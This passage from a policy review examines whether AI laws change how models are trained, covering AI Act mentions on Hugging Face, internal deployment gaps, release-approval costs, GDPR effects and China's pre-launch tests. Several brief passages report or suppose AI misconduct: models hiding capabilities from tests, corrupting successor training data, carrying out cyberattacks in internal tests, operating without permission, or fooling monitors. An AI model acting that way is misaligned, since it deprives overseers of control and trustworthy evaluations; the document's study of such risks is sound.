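Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for more direct signs of a law's influence by searching Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models and datasets, for mentions of the AI Act. The data ran to early September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. It included more than 4.2 million cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or application), a million discussions and the short notes attached to 73 million changes.

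Two people read and sorted all of the roughly 3,300 matches into categories, agreeing 96% of the time. Many matches had nothing to do with the law. For example, the search term "AIA" is also the code for the Arosi language. After the researchers removed these and any text not in English, 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 change notes remained. Only about one card in 3,000 mentioned the Act.

About 81% of those cards contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long. Some owners said they complied, and others said compliance was the user's responsibility. Few explained how they had met any requirement. Users also rarely policed one another. They alleged violations in only fifteen discussions, and one user started ten of those.

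The content of the Act offers a simpler explanation for this than symbolic compliance. For most general-purpose models, the Act mainly requires developers to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of free open-source models below the most capable class have only the last two duties. Developers who respond with documents are doing what the law requires, so their model cards are little evidence of how they would respond to a rule on model behaviour.

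The study also can't detect retraining. The researchers read the notes attached to changes, not the changes themselves, so their count would miss a developer who retrained a model because of the Act but didn't mention the Act. They caution against treating a mention as proof of compliance or its absence as proof of a violation. The study doesn't cover private or access-restricted repositories either, and the leading commercial models aren't available for download.

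One discussion does link the Act to a concrete decision about a model. The owners of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, retired versions 2.0 and 2.1 partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements", and gave no sign of retraining them.

### Changing training to escape a rule

Companies can also respond to a law by designing their technology so that the law no longer applies. In a 2003 article, Tim Wu described how the designers of file-sharing programs tried to avoid copyright law through the way they built the software. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on Wu's article and argues that AI companies use some privacy and safety techniques in a similar way, either to avoid existing rules or to influence future ones.

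One of their examples of avoidance is synthetic data, which is generated by a computer rather than collected from people. Privacy laws cover information about identifiable individuals, so a developer can argue that they don't apply to generated records. Developers can make a similar argument about copyright. Adobe promoted its Firefly image generator as designed not to infringe copyright, yet as much as 14% of its training images may have come from Midjourney, a rival generator trained on real-world data. Another example is federated learning, in which users' own devices do part of the training and the company never gathers the raw data. Google told the EU in 2021 that such techniques would make it hard to demonstrate compliance with the dataset requirements in the draft AI Act.

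Synthetic data and federated learning complicate the claim that developers leave training alone, since both change how developers train a model. A rule about data may be part of the reason, but developers make the change to fall outside the rule, and the finished model may behave just as it would have otherwise. A change in training is therefore not enough to show that a rule achieved its purpose.

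Yew and Judge's main example of how companies influence future rules is testing models for dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support their voluntary commitments but too new to support binding law. In 2024 Amodei told California legislators that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

The paper makes a conceptual argument, largely from public statements, and does not measure any company's training. Yew and Judge say the techniques may still protect people. That makes motives hard to establish, because encryption can both keep users' messages private and save a company the expense of answering subpoenas.

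### Rules that a filter cannot satisfy

The main objection to this view is that filters work only when the provider controls the software between the user and the model, and when a classifier can recognise the harm.

The provider loses that control when it publishes the weights. If a law held developers responsible for what downloaded copies do, they would have to train the models differently or stop publishing them. The AI Act puts little of this pressure on the developers of most free open-source models, because it partly exempts those models. The exemption therefore covers many of the models whose training matters most.

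Recognition fails when harmful and harmless requests look the same. A programmer who wants to repair a security flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may both ask a model to find it. During the export controls on Fable 5, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* (2026) that no classifier could separate offensive from defensive requests this finely. He thought Anthropic could stop people from getting round the classifiers only by no longer trying to block such requests or by removing much of the model's ability to write code. The new classifier's 99% success rate applies to one known technique, so it doesn't settle whether he is right.

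But if two requests are identical, training can't teach the model to tell them apart either. It can only make the model worse at the whole task, and few developers would choose to sell a model that codes badly. They could instead check who the customer is before granting access, which also happens outside the weights. Training still has an advantage for harms that build up over a conversation, such as encouraging delusions, because correcting them removes no useful ability.

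## The case that release is the wrong point of control

Retraining and filtering are both ways to satisfy a rule that applies when a model goes on sale. Some critics think governments shouldn't build their rules around that moment. Some of them want governments to act earlier, because companies use models internally before the public sees them. Others think conditions on release delay useful products and give officials too much power, and most of this second group want governments to do less.

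### Harm before release

AI developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for later models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used the Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development. If such a model had aims its developer didn't intend, it could skew safety research, hide weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data.

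Staff may also use a different model from the one customers get. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Some internal systems can also change experimental code and launch training runs. A release rule might therefore lead a developer to train refusals into its public model while its engineers keep using a helpful-only version.

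METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. SiliconANGLE reports that three Anthropic models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, including one the company had not yet released. No condition on release could have stopped the unreleased model. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". Senior staff disagreed about the change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

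### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper reviewed the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found three gaps in how they cover internal use.

The first problem is scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A developer could argue that months of daily use were still part of development. The federal bill bans the deployment of models that don't comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model used only inside the company.

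Another gap arises when a company assesses a model only at fixed points, because the model can change in between. A company has to keep a commercial product fairly stable for its customers, but it can change an internal model every day. Suppose it assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on company code and connecting it to new tools. SB 53 requires a summary of internal risks every quarter, and between summaries the developer uses its own criteria to determine which changes it must disclose. If staff class each change as minor, they may disclose nothing, even if the changes together make the model far more capable.

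Finally, regulators lack information about internal models. Users, journalists and outside researchers find faults in products on sale, but they can't see models that companies use only internally. New York requires large developers to register, so the state knows which companies to watch, but not which models they run. Both states receive summaries of each company's risk assessments rather than the test results, and neither law gives officials an independent way to check the summaries. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first need to know which companies to ask.

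Kwon and Casper analyse legal texts and don't show that any company has exploited a gap in the law. Their analysis and the EU's Code, which includes duties during development, both show that legislators have begun to regulate internal use. The laws Kwon and Casper describe are weakest at letting anyone verify what a company reports.

### Proposals to act earlier

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate the company as a whole, for example by imposing duties on any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They prefer this to a threshold based on the computing used to train a model, such as the 10²⁶ operations proposed in SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading ones at mathematics and coding but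 almost certainly fell below that threshold. A threshold based on dangerous behaviour would give developers a reason not to look for it. Regulating uses would do little about a model that deceives people, since its users can seldom detect or correct what it learned in training.

Company-wide duties could range from publishing information to undergoing inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants. A developer might have to report regularly on any dangerous tendencies it finds in models it is training, storing or using. It would then no longer matter whether an updated model counted as new. Companies might try to escape these duties by dividing their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one. Smaller companies may eventually be able to build dangerous models, a harder problem for which Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have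 no very good answer. They also leave the content of the duties open, so their proposal establishes who must answer to a regulator without specifying how anyone must train a model.

Requiring approval for training runs would regulate training directly. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a licence for any run above 10²⁵ operations. Applicants would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations argues that governments should define systems that nobody may build and require safety guarantees before work starts, partly because advanced models may recognise tests and hide what they can do. But a regulator would have no model to test before training, so it would have to judge a plan. It would also have to decide what counts towards the 10²⁵ limit, such as failed runs or the computing used to generate synthetic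 data.

A third proposal is to assess models during development, on a schedule independent of releases. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have begun operating without permission on a small scale, but could not have made those operations hard to stop. The pilot shows that outsiders can assess models before release, but it was voluntary, and any company could have left without the public finding out. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

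Charnock and colleagues suggest questions that a mandatory version could include, such as how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. Developers could give the sensitive answers to regulators in confidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends evaluating the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins.

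### When inspection is worth its cost

The best stage for a check depends on what the check costs, how well a penalty deters and whether anyone can undo the harm. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) illustrate the choice in *Regulating Algorithms* with the example of a lender that trains a model to decide who gets credit. The lender can adopt a risky policy, which lends to many people, or a conservative one.

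The risky policy earns the lender 6 in a good economy and 2 in a bad one. The conservative policy earns 4 and 1. The regulator values wide access to credit but worries about borrowers who can't repay, so it scores the risky policy at 5 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, and the conservative policy at 2 in both. A quarter of the time, the training data show that a bad economy is certain. Otherwise the chance of a good economy is two-thirds. The lender always prefers the risky policy, and the regulator does too unless the data show that a bad economy is certain.

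In the table, c is the cost of one inspection of the model and its training data.

| Rule | Lender's choice | Lender's expected profit | Regulator's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always risky | 4 | 2 |
| Limit on how the lender may use data, set before training | Always risky | 4 | 2 |
| Severe penalty for any bad outcome | Always conservative | 2.5 | 2 |
| Inspection before deployment | Conservative only when a bad economy is certain | 3.75 | 2.75 − c |
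| Inspection only after a bad outcome | Conservative only when a bad economy is certain | 3.75 | 2.75 − c/4 |

The severe penalty cuts profit to −6 after a bad outcome. Even when the data are promising, the risky policy has an expected profit of only 2 (two-thirds of 6, minus one-third of 6), while the conservative policy has 3. The lender therefore avoids loans that the regulator wanted it to make. An inspector can instead ask whether the choice was reasonable given the data, so the lender isn't penalized for bad luck. Inspecting before deployment is better than having no rule if c is below 0.75. Inspecting only after a bad outcome costs less, because bad outcomes occur only a quarter of the time.

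But waiting works only if the penalty is severe enough. When a bad economy is certain, the conservative policy earns the lender 1. If the risky policy still earned 1.5 after the harshest available penalty, the lender would choose it. An AI developer could be in a similar position if its model might do more damage than the company could ever pay for. In that case, a check before deployment is better.

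A rule before training achieves nothing in this example, but Gillis and colleagues say one makes more sense when the firm's interests differ sharply from the public's, when the regulator can't observe training, or when the restriction sacrifices little. Checking compliance before training also helps if someone might steal the finished model. People who fear catastrophe from AI often believe that several of these conditions hold. The lender's model harms nobody until the lender uses it on real applicants, but if an AI model can do damage during development, even an inspection just before release comes too late.

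### The cost of asking permission

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for company-wide duties, has also made one of the clearest cases against requiring approval for individual releases. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a nominally voluntary testing programme for the most advanced models. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball argues that the programme had become a licensing system in practice, and that even the administration didn't know what a company had to do to pass. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he adds that developers recover much of the cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Ball had a personal stake, since he was about to join OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

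The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) supports its prediction of delay by citing American safety reviews for new aircraft, which take five to nine years. The delays to AI models in 2026 were much shorter. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) dates OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 to June 26, and the Center for American Progress cites a July 8 report that the government had cleared a broad launch. If a developer has about four months to recover its costs, those twelve days are a tenth of that time. OpenAI probably lost less than a tenth of the model's sales, because selected partners could already use it and OpenAI could still sell its older models. If rivals faced the same wait, OpenAI would also have lost less ground to them.

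The twelve-day delay was observed, but its net harm is still a prediction. Measuring it fully would require counting the revenue OpenAI lost, what users would have gained from earlier access, and any harm the wait prevented. Stratfor's warning that the restrictions could help Chinese competitors is also a forecast.

Approval could also favour large firms, because much of its cost doesn't depend on a company's size. If an application cost $5 million, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on the application, while one with $20 million would spend 25%. Legislators can avoid most of this effect by exempting small developers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests covering only companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Companies just below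 such a threshold would have some reason to stay below it.

State influence is harder to prevent with an exemption. An official who can hold up a product can ask for changes that have nothing to do with safety. The Center for Data Innovation argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone very differently if the government could easily have blocked all the company's commercial releases. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points to China, where a light registration requirement grew into a system in which regulators withheld approval until a model's ideology satisfied them. Officials could exert this kind of influence without changing anyone's training, by demanding filters instead.

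The American interventions of June 2026 concerned security and who could use the models, not the opinions the models expressed, but they still show how much discretion officials had. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the export controls on Claude Fable 5 "chaotic", and the Center for American Progress argues that the threat of such controls makes the testing programme voluntary in name only. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticises the administration for relying on broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rules. These criticisms apply to unwritten requirements at any stage. Earlier control could make the problem worse, because a regulator with access to a company all year would have more opportunities to apply pressure than one that reviewed a single launch.

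### Using release to enforce earlier duties

Gillis and colleagues distinguish the stage a rule governs from the stage at which someone checks compliance. A regulator can therefore set rules for training and check compliance at release. It could require records of how the developer trained the model, test results from earlier versions and a log of incidents during internal use. A developer that expected to need this evidence would have to start collecting it during development.

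Kwon and Casper list the similar option of restricting a company's releases until it shows that its internal use complies. Anthropic's framework combines the two stages in more detail. Every six months, a developer would publish a risk report that also covered any internal model substantially riskier than the ones it sells. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models. If the developer broke these duties, or if it or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, an agency could stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. To prevent political misuse of this power, Anthropic suggests making the agency go to court, limiting it to a fixed list of violations and requiring it to treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in their design, but the safeguards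 address much of Ball's complaint about unknown requirements.

A rule on release can deter harm inside a company but can't physically prevent it. It also has little force against a developer that doesn't want to release its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that uses a powerful model to make money on financial markets. But for now, leading developers depend heavily on sales. If Ball is right that revenue from the months after release pays for much of a model's training, the threat of losing that revenue gives a regulator considerable influence over what developers do before release.

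The regulator also needs enough staff to examine the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, which could not block a release. If CAISI missed the deadline for an evaluation, the developer could go ahead without it, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every major release. The institute thinks that, with about five leading developers to cover, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

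## One model for every market, or several? Evidence from data protection

A government can block a release only in its own territory, but large developers sell the same models in many countries. If a developer retrains a model to satisfy one government, users everywhere may get the new version. If it builds a regional version or stays out of that market, the model doesn't change elsewhere. Technology companies have faced this kind of choice since May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. The GDPR covers almost any use of information about identifiable people, including training a model on their posts and conversations.

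### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. It has a de jure form, in which other governments copy the rules, and a de facto form, in which companies follow them outside the EU even where no local law requires it. The de facto form matters more here, since it could change a model for users whose governments have no similar rules.

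Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's work to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They expect companies to take an EU rule abroad when five conditions hold:

- The EU market is large, and the companies that serve it also sell elsewhere.
- The EU's rule is stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respect.
- The EU has the expertise and the penalties to enforce it.
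- Customers and companies don't readily leave when the rule raises prices or lowers quality.
- Keeping separate versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

The last condition depends on how early in production the versions have to diverge. Tesla could split them late. When European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, it limited Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left cars elsewhere unchanged. A chatbot provider can likewise use internet addresses to show only European users a notice that they are talking to a machine. But a rule on training data may force what Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", in which the developer has to collect different data and train a separate model. This is expensive because developers normally spread the cost of one model over all their customers.

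Suppose a developer makes $1 billion a year in profit in the EU and $4 billion elsewhere, and the EU forbids one kind of training data. A model trained without that data is slightly worse, so selling it outside the EU would cut profit there by 2%, or $80 million. Keeping a second model for the rest of the world would cost $300 million a year, so the developer would earn more by selling the compliant model everywhere. If a $2 million filter would satisfy the EU instead, the developer would use it only in the EU.

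Early forking doesn't guarantee a single model, however. If the compliant model cut profit elsewhere by 10%, or $400 million, a second model would be cheaper. And if the EU market were worth only $50 million a year, the developer would leave it.

The GDPR's reach depends partly on whose data a company uses. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) explains that it applies to companies established in the EU and to companies elsewhere that collect data about people in the EU. A developer can leave Europeans' posts out of its training data, keep Americans' posts in, and sell the resulting model everywhere. The European rule then affects the weights every customer gets, even though it protects only Europeans' privacy.

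### What the GDPR did to companies

Websites offer a clear example of late forking. Martin and von Grafenstein's *Innovation and the GDPR* reviews a study of third-party cookies, small files that let outside companies track a site's visitors. On European news and media sites, the average number of cookies for a European visitor fell from about 87 just before the GDPR applied to about 32 just after, then climbed back to about 58, reversing almost half of the drop. For visitors from outside Europe, the number soon exceeded its old level. The sites could easily tell the two groups apart, and they protected only the group the law covered.

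Data inside companies are harder to observe. Demirer and colleagues used records from a global cloud-computing provider for 2015 to 2021 to compare companies that operated only in the EU with similar companies that operated only in the United States, before and after the GDPR. This difference-in-differences design uses the American trend to estimate what the European companies would have done without the law. Two years after the law began to apply, the European companies stored 25.7% less data and used 15.4% less computing than the American trend implied.

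From these changes, Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of using data by 22.4% on average. Companies could not easily replace data with more computing, because they needed the two together. But data were a small part of their spending, so total production costs rose by about 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software.

Martin and von Grafenstein reject this as evidence that the GDPR slowed the use of data. European demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, so the gap reflects slower growth rather than a fall. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated, which could have produced much of the gap without any privacy law. They also doubt that the law made storage more expensive relative to computing, since it regulates both. In their account, manufacturers had the largest drop, and they are unlikely to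 use more personal data than software companies.

Even if the estimate is right, it can't show whether companies applied the GDPR outside Europe. To keep the two groups separate, Demirer and colleagues excluded multinationals, which are the companies that would apply a European rule abroad. The leading AI developers sell in both markets, so they resemble the companies that the study excluded.

The effect in app stores seemed to be much larger and to reach users everywhere. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

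A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of the missing apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that were low-quality or broke its privacy rules. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day, over a month before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of revenue on Google's store, which makes it harder to believe that a European law drove out a third of the apps.

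The finding about new apps is better supported. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. The fall began before the law applied, as it would if developers anticipated the cost, but other changes in the app business could have happened at the same time. Neither finding concerns how developers trained models.

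The closest statistical evidence on training comes from patents. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries by how much data the methods needed. Deep learning counted as data-intensive, while the data-saving group included hand-written rules, synthetic data and transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned from another task. Companies more exposed to EU markets moved towards data-saving methods after the GDPR, and the effect came mainly from companies based in the EU. Those companies increased data-saving patents by 1.6 percentage points and reduced data-intensive ones by 1.5 points, according to figures from the paper quoted in *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*

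This suggests that a data rule can redirect research into training methods. But the shift was small, and the data end in 2021, before ChatGPT. A patent also doesn't show that a company used the method in a product. Since European companies account for most of the shift, the study gives little reason to think that the GDPR changed how American developers trained models for worldwide use.

Martin and von Grafenstein report that in 2024, 52% of the German companies surveyed by the digital industry association Bitkom said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI. About half of those said the law made it more complicated to train with enough data. These are self-reported complaints, so they can't show how the companies' models would have differed without the law.

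### Italy and ChatGPT

Data protection authorities have also acted directly against AI developers. On March 30, 2023, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Ten days earlier, a data breach had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with fuller privacy notices, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

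In the same week, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users everywhere a setting that kept new conversations out of training. The timing fits a Brussels effect, but business customers had their own reasons to keep conversations private. The form and the setting could change the training data for later models, but only for people who used them, and they did not remove anything from the weights of models OpenAI had already trained.

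The Garante then examined the training itself. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine after finding that OpenAI had used people's data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports. It also ordered OpenAI to run a media campaign about AI training. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on March 18, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) confirms that the annulment cancelled the campaign order as well as the fine.

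The court annulled the €15 million fine because it held that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction, and it did not decide whether the training was lawful. Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds* explains that OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* calls the penalty the only GDPR fine on a generative AI launch. The 2023 emergency order, which took OpenAI out of the Italian market within days, therefore had a more visible effect than the fine that followed a long investigation.

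### Ireland, Meta and X

The Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the largest cases because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 finding by a civil liberties group that 98% of the major cases referred to the commission remained unresolved. The commission acted sooner on AI training, and mostly through negotiation.

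In June 2024, the Irish regulator asked Meta to pause its plan to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe, and Meta agreed. Meta objected that models trained without these posts would understand Europe's languages and culture less well. It continued to use public posts from the United States. In May 2025, it began training on European posts after changing its notices and making it easier for users to object. A German court had refused a consumer group's request to stop it.

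Here an authority did affect training data before training took place. The exclusion applied only to Europeans, and after less than a year it applied only to those who objected. Any model Meta trained on its users' posts in the meantime would have lacked this new European material wherever people used it. Nobody outside Meta could compare versions trained with and without the posts, so it is unknown whether the gap noticeably changed the model's answers.

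X, formerly Twitter, had already started using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok model when the Irish regulator took it to court in August 2024. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected from Europeans between May 7 and August 1, and in September it made the commitment permanent. The commitment outlasted Meta's pause, but it covered only about three months of posts and didn't include retraining Grok without them. In April 2025 the regulator opened a new inquiry into X's use of European posts for Grok, so the settlement hadn't ended the practice.

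### Can an authority order a model's deletion?

Deleting data that a developer had no right to use doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, how the GDPR applies to such models. In a December 2024 opinion, the board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To claim that it is, a developer has to show that the chance of extracting anyone's data from it is insignificant.

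The consequences of unlawful training depend on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, the original violation may make its later use unlawful too, and an authority can order the developer to delete the dataset or even the model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, so the violation in training need not make its use unlawful.

Developers therefore have a reason to choose training methods that stop a model from memorising people's details. But the board also treats limits on a model's outputs as relevant evidence, so developers can rely to some extent on safeguards outside the weights. The opinion guides national authorities in future cases but did not itself require any company to change a model.

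American regulators have gone further with narrower systems. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built with customers' photos without proper consent. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built with data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms built from images of shoppers.

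A deletion order is more certain than any fine to affect a model's weights, and it removes the model for every user, not only for the people whose data the company misused. The company can still build a replacement with lawful data. These orders concerned specialised systems, which cost far less to replace than a general-purpose model. Deleting a general-purpose model could destroy hundreds of millions of dollars of work because of a small part of its training data, so a regulator would probably face much stronger resistance. The threat of deletion might still make developers keep better records of where their data came from.

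European law on this point may also loosen. In late 2025 the EU was considering proposals to narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier to train general-purpose models on such data, according to Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025). A developer that expected these changes would have less reason to rebuild its training methods around the stricter rule.

### Companies that cite the AI Act

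An analysis by the Thomson Reuters Foundation appears to show the AI Act spreading the way the GDPR did. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, and says these non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow it.

Of the 2,973 companies in the sample, only 13% had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, cited the Act. The 47% is a share of those 205, so it represents about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. About 34 of the 96 are American.

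The same article explains that the Act also covers organisations, wherever they are based, if people in the EU use their AI systems or those systems' outputs affect people there. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* separates this legal reach from voluntary adoption. An American company that sells AI in Germany and cites the Act may be acknowledging a law that binds it. To count the companies that follow the Act voluntarily, the Foundation would need to know which ones had no European business. It would also need to know whether companies changed what they sold outside the EU before it could find a Brussels effect on products.

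The disclosures also provide little evidence about training. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* notes that the dataset comes from public documents and companies' answers to a survey. A legal department can add a reference to the Act without consulting an engineer, and a company that buys its AI has no training to change. Companies' practices also lag behind their policies. Only 12.4% of the companies require a person to review individual AI decisions, and Thomson Reuters reports from the same project that 72% carry out no AI impact assessments.

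Outsiders can't easily check what companies say about their data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that privacy authorities can't assess whether models learned from sensitive information unless developers disclose their training data. A better test of the Brussels effect would compare the training data or weights of a company's European product with those of its product elsewhere.

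### Products that Europe received late or in a different form

Some companies have launched AI products later in Europe than elsewhere. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in about 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July. The Irish regulator had asked for more information about privacy, and later said Google had improved its transparency and users' controls. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from iPhones in Europe until spring 2025, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, rather than any rule about training.

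Meta used a licence to separate the markets. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the licence for the versions that could interpret images did not cover use by individuals and companies based in the EU. They could still use the text-only versions, and European consumers could use products that other companies had built on the restricted models. Meta had complained that European regulators were unpredictable, particularly about training on Europeans' data. The licence let it respond without preparing different weights for Europe.

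Such decisions contradict the simplest version of the Brussels effect, in which a company makes one compliant product and sells it everywhere. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article that is otherwise hopeful about the Act's reach, acknowledges that some American companies have redesigned only their European services. The companies' explanations call for some caution, because a company may also delay a product to put pressure on legislators, or for ordinary technical reasons. Delays and regional versions are still consistent with Siegmann and Anderljung's account, which predicts them wherever a company can separate its markets late in production. A launch date or a licence is about as late as a company can act.

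## Do content rules reach the weights? Evidence from China

European privacy law mostly let companies adapt their products late, with a notice, a regional block or a licence. China's condition is harder to meet that way, because a company has to test its model's answers, including answers about politics, before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public. If a launch condition can change training, the change should be visible in Chinese models.

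### The test before launch

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the main duties. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before release. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute.

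The passing scores are in a separate technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually known as TC260-003. TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that the document sets the standard for the Article 17 assessment. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued a national version, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei were among the companies that helped draft it. Both versions use these figures:

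| What the provider checks | Sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample before and after collection | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| All training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| All training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% acceptable |
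| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused |

The 2024 document requires the samples and scores but only recommends the question bank sizes. The 2025 standard keeps the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate in its main text, but moves most of the other figures to an appendix for reference.

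An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these come under socialist values, a heading that includes subversion and separatism but also violence and pornography. The question bank has at least 50 questions on each of the eight, or at least 400 in total.

The 90% pass rate applies to content "directly output by the model", before any other processing, so a filter that replaces bad answers afterwards shouldn't improve the score. Providers must also treat the safety of answers as a main measure of quality during training, and use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to correct problems found later. Under the 2024 document, a company that builds its service on someone else's model must choose a registered one, which puts pressure on the original developer too.

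Providers still have some room to comply in other ways. They can run the assessment themselves with their own questions, and under the 2024 document they can use a different measure if they prove it works equally well. Both versions also require software that screens what users type, so Chinese companies need filters however they train their models.

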